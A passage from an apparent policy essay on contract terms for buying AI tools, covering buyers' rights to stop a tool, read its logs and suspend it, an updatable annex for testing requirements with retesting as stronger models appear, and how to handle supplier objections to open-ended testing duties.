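Some of the clauses should go out of date slowly, because hospitals will need to be able to stop a tool, read its logs and reconnect a computer whatever model the tool uses. The parts that depend on current AI, such as the testing model, its computing budget and the number of days allowed for a fix, belong in an annex that the parties can change without renegotiating the contract. The annex could require the supplier to test with a model no more than six months older than the best one it can get, and to repeat the test within 30 days of a much stronger model becoming widely available.

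Suppliers will object that they cannot price a duty that may grow. Limiting the number of repeat tests per year, and having the buyer pay for any beyond the limit, would answer most of that objection. The buyer should also be able to reduce the tool's powers without the supplier's consent while the two sides argue about the rest. GSA's final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the supplier had fixed the performance problem.
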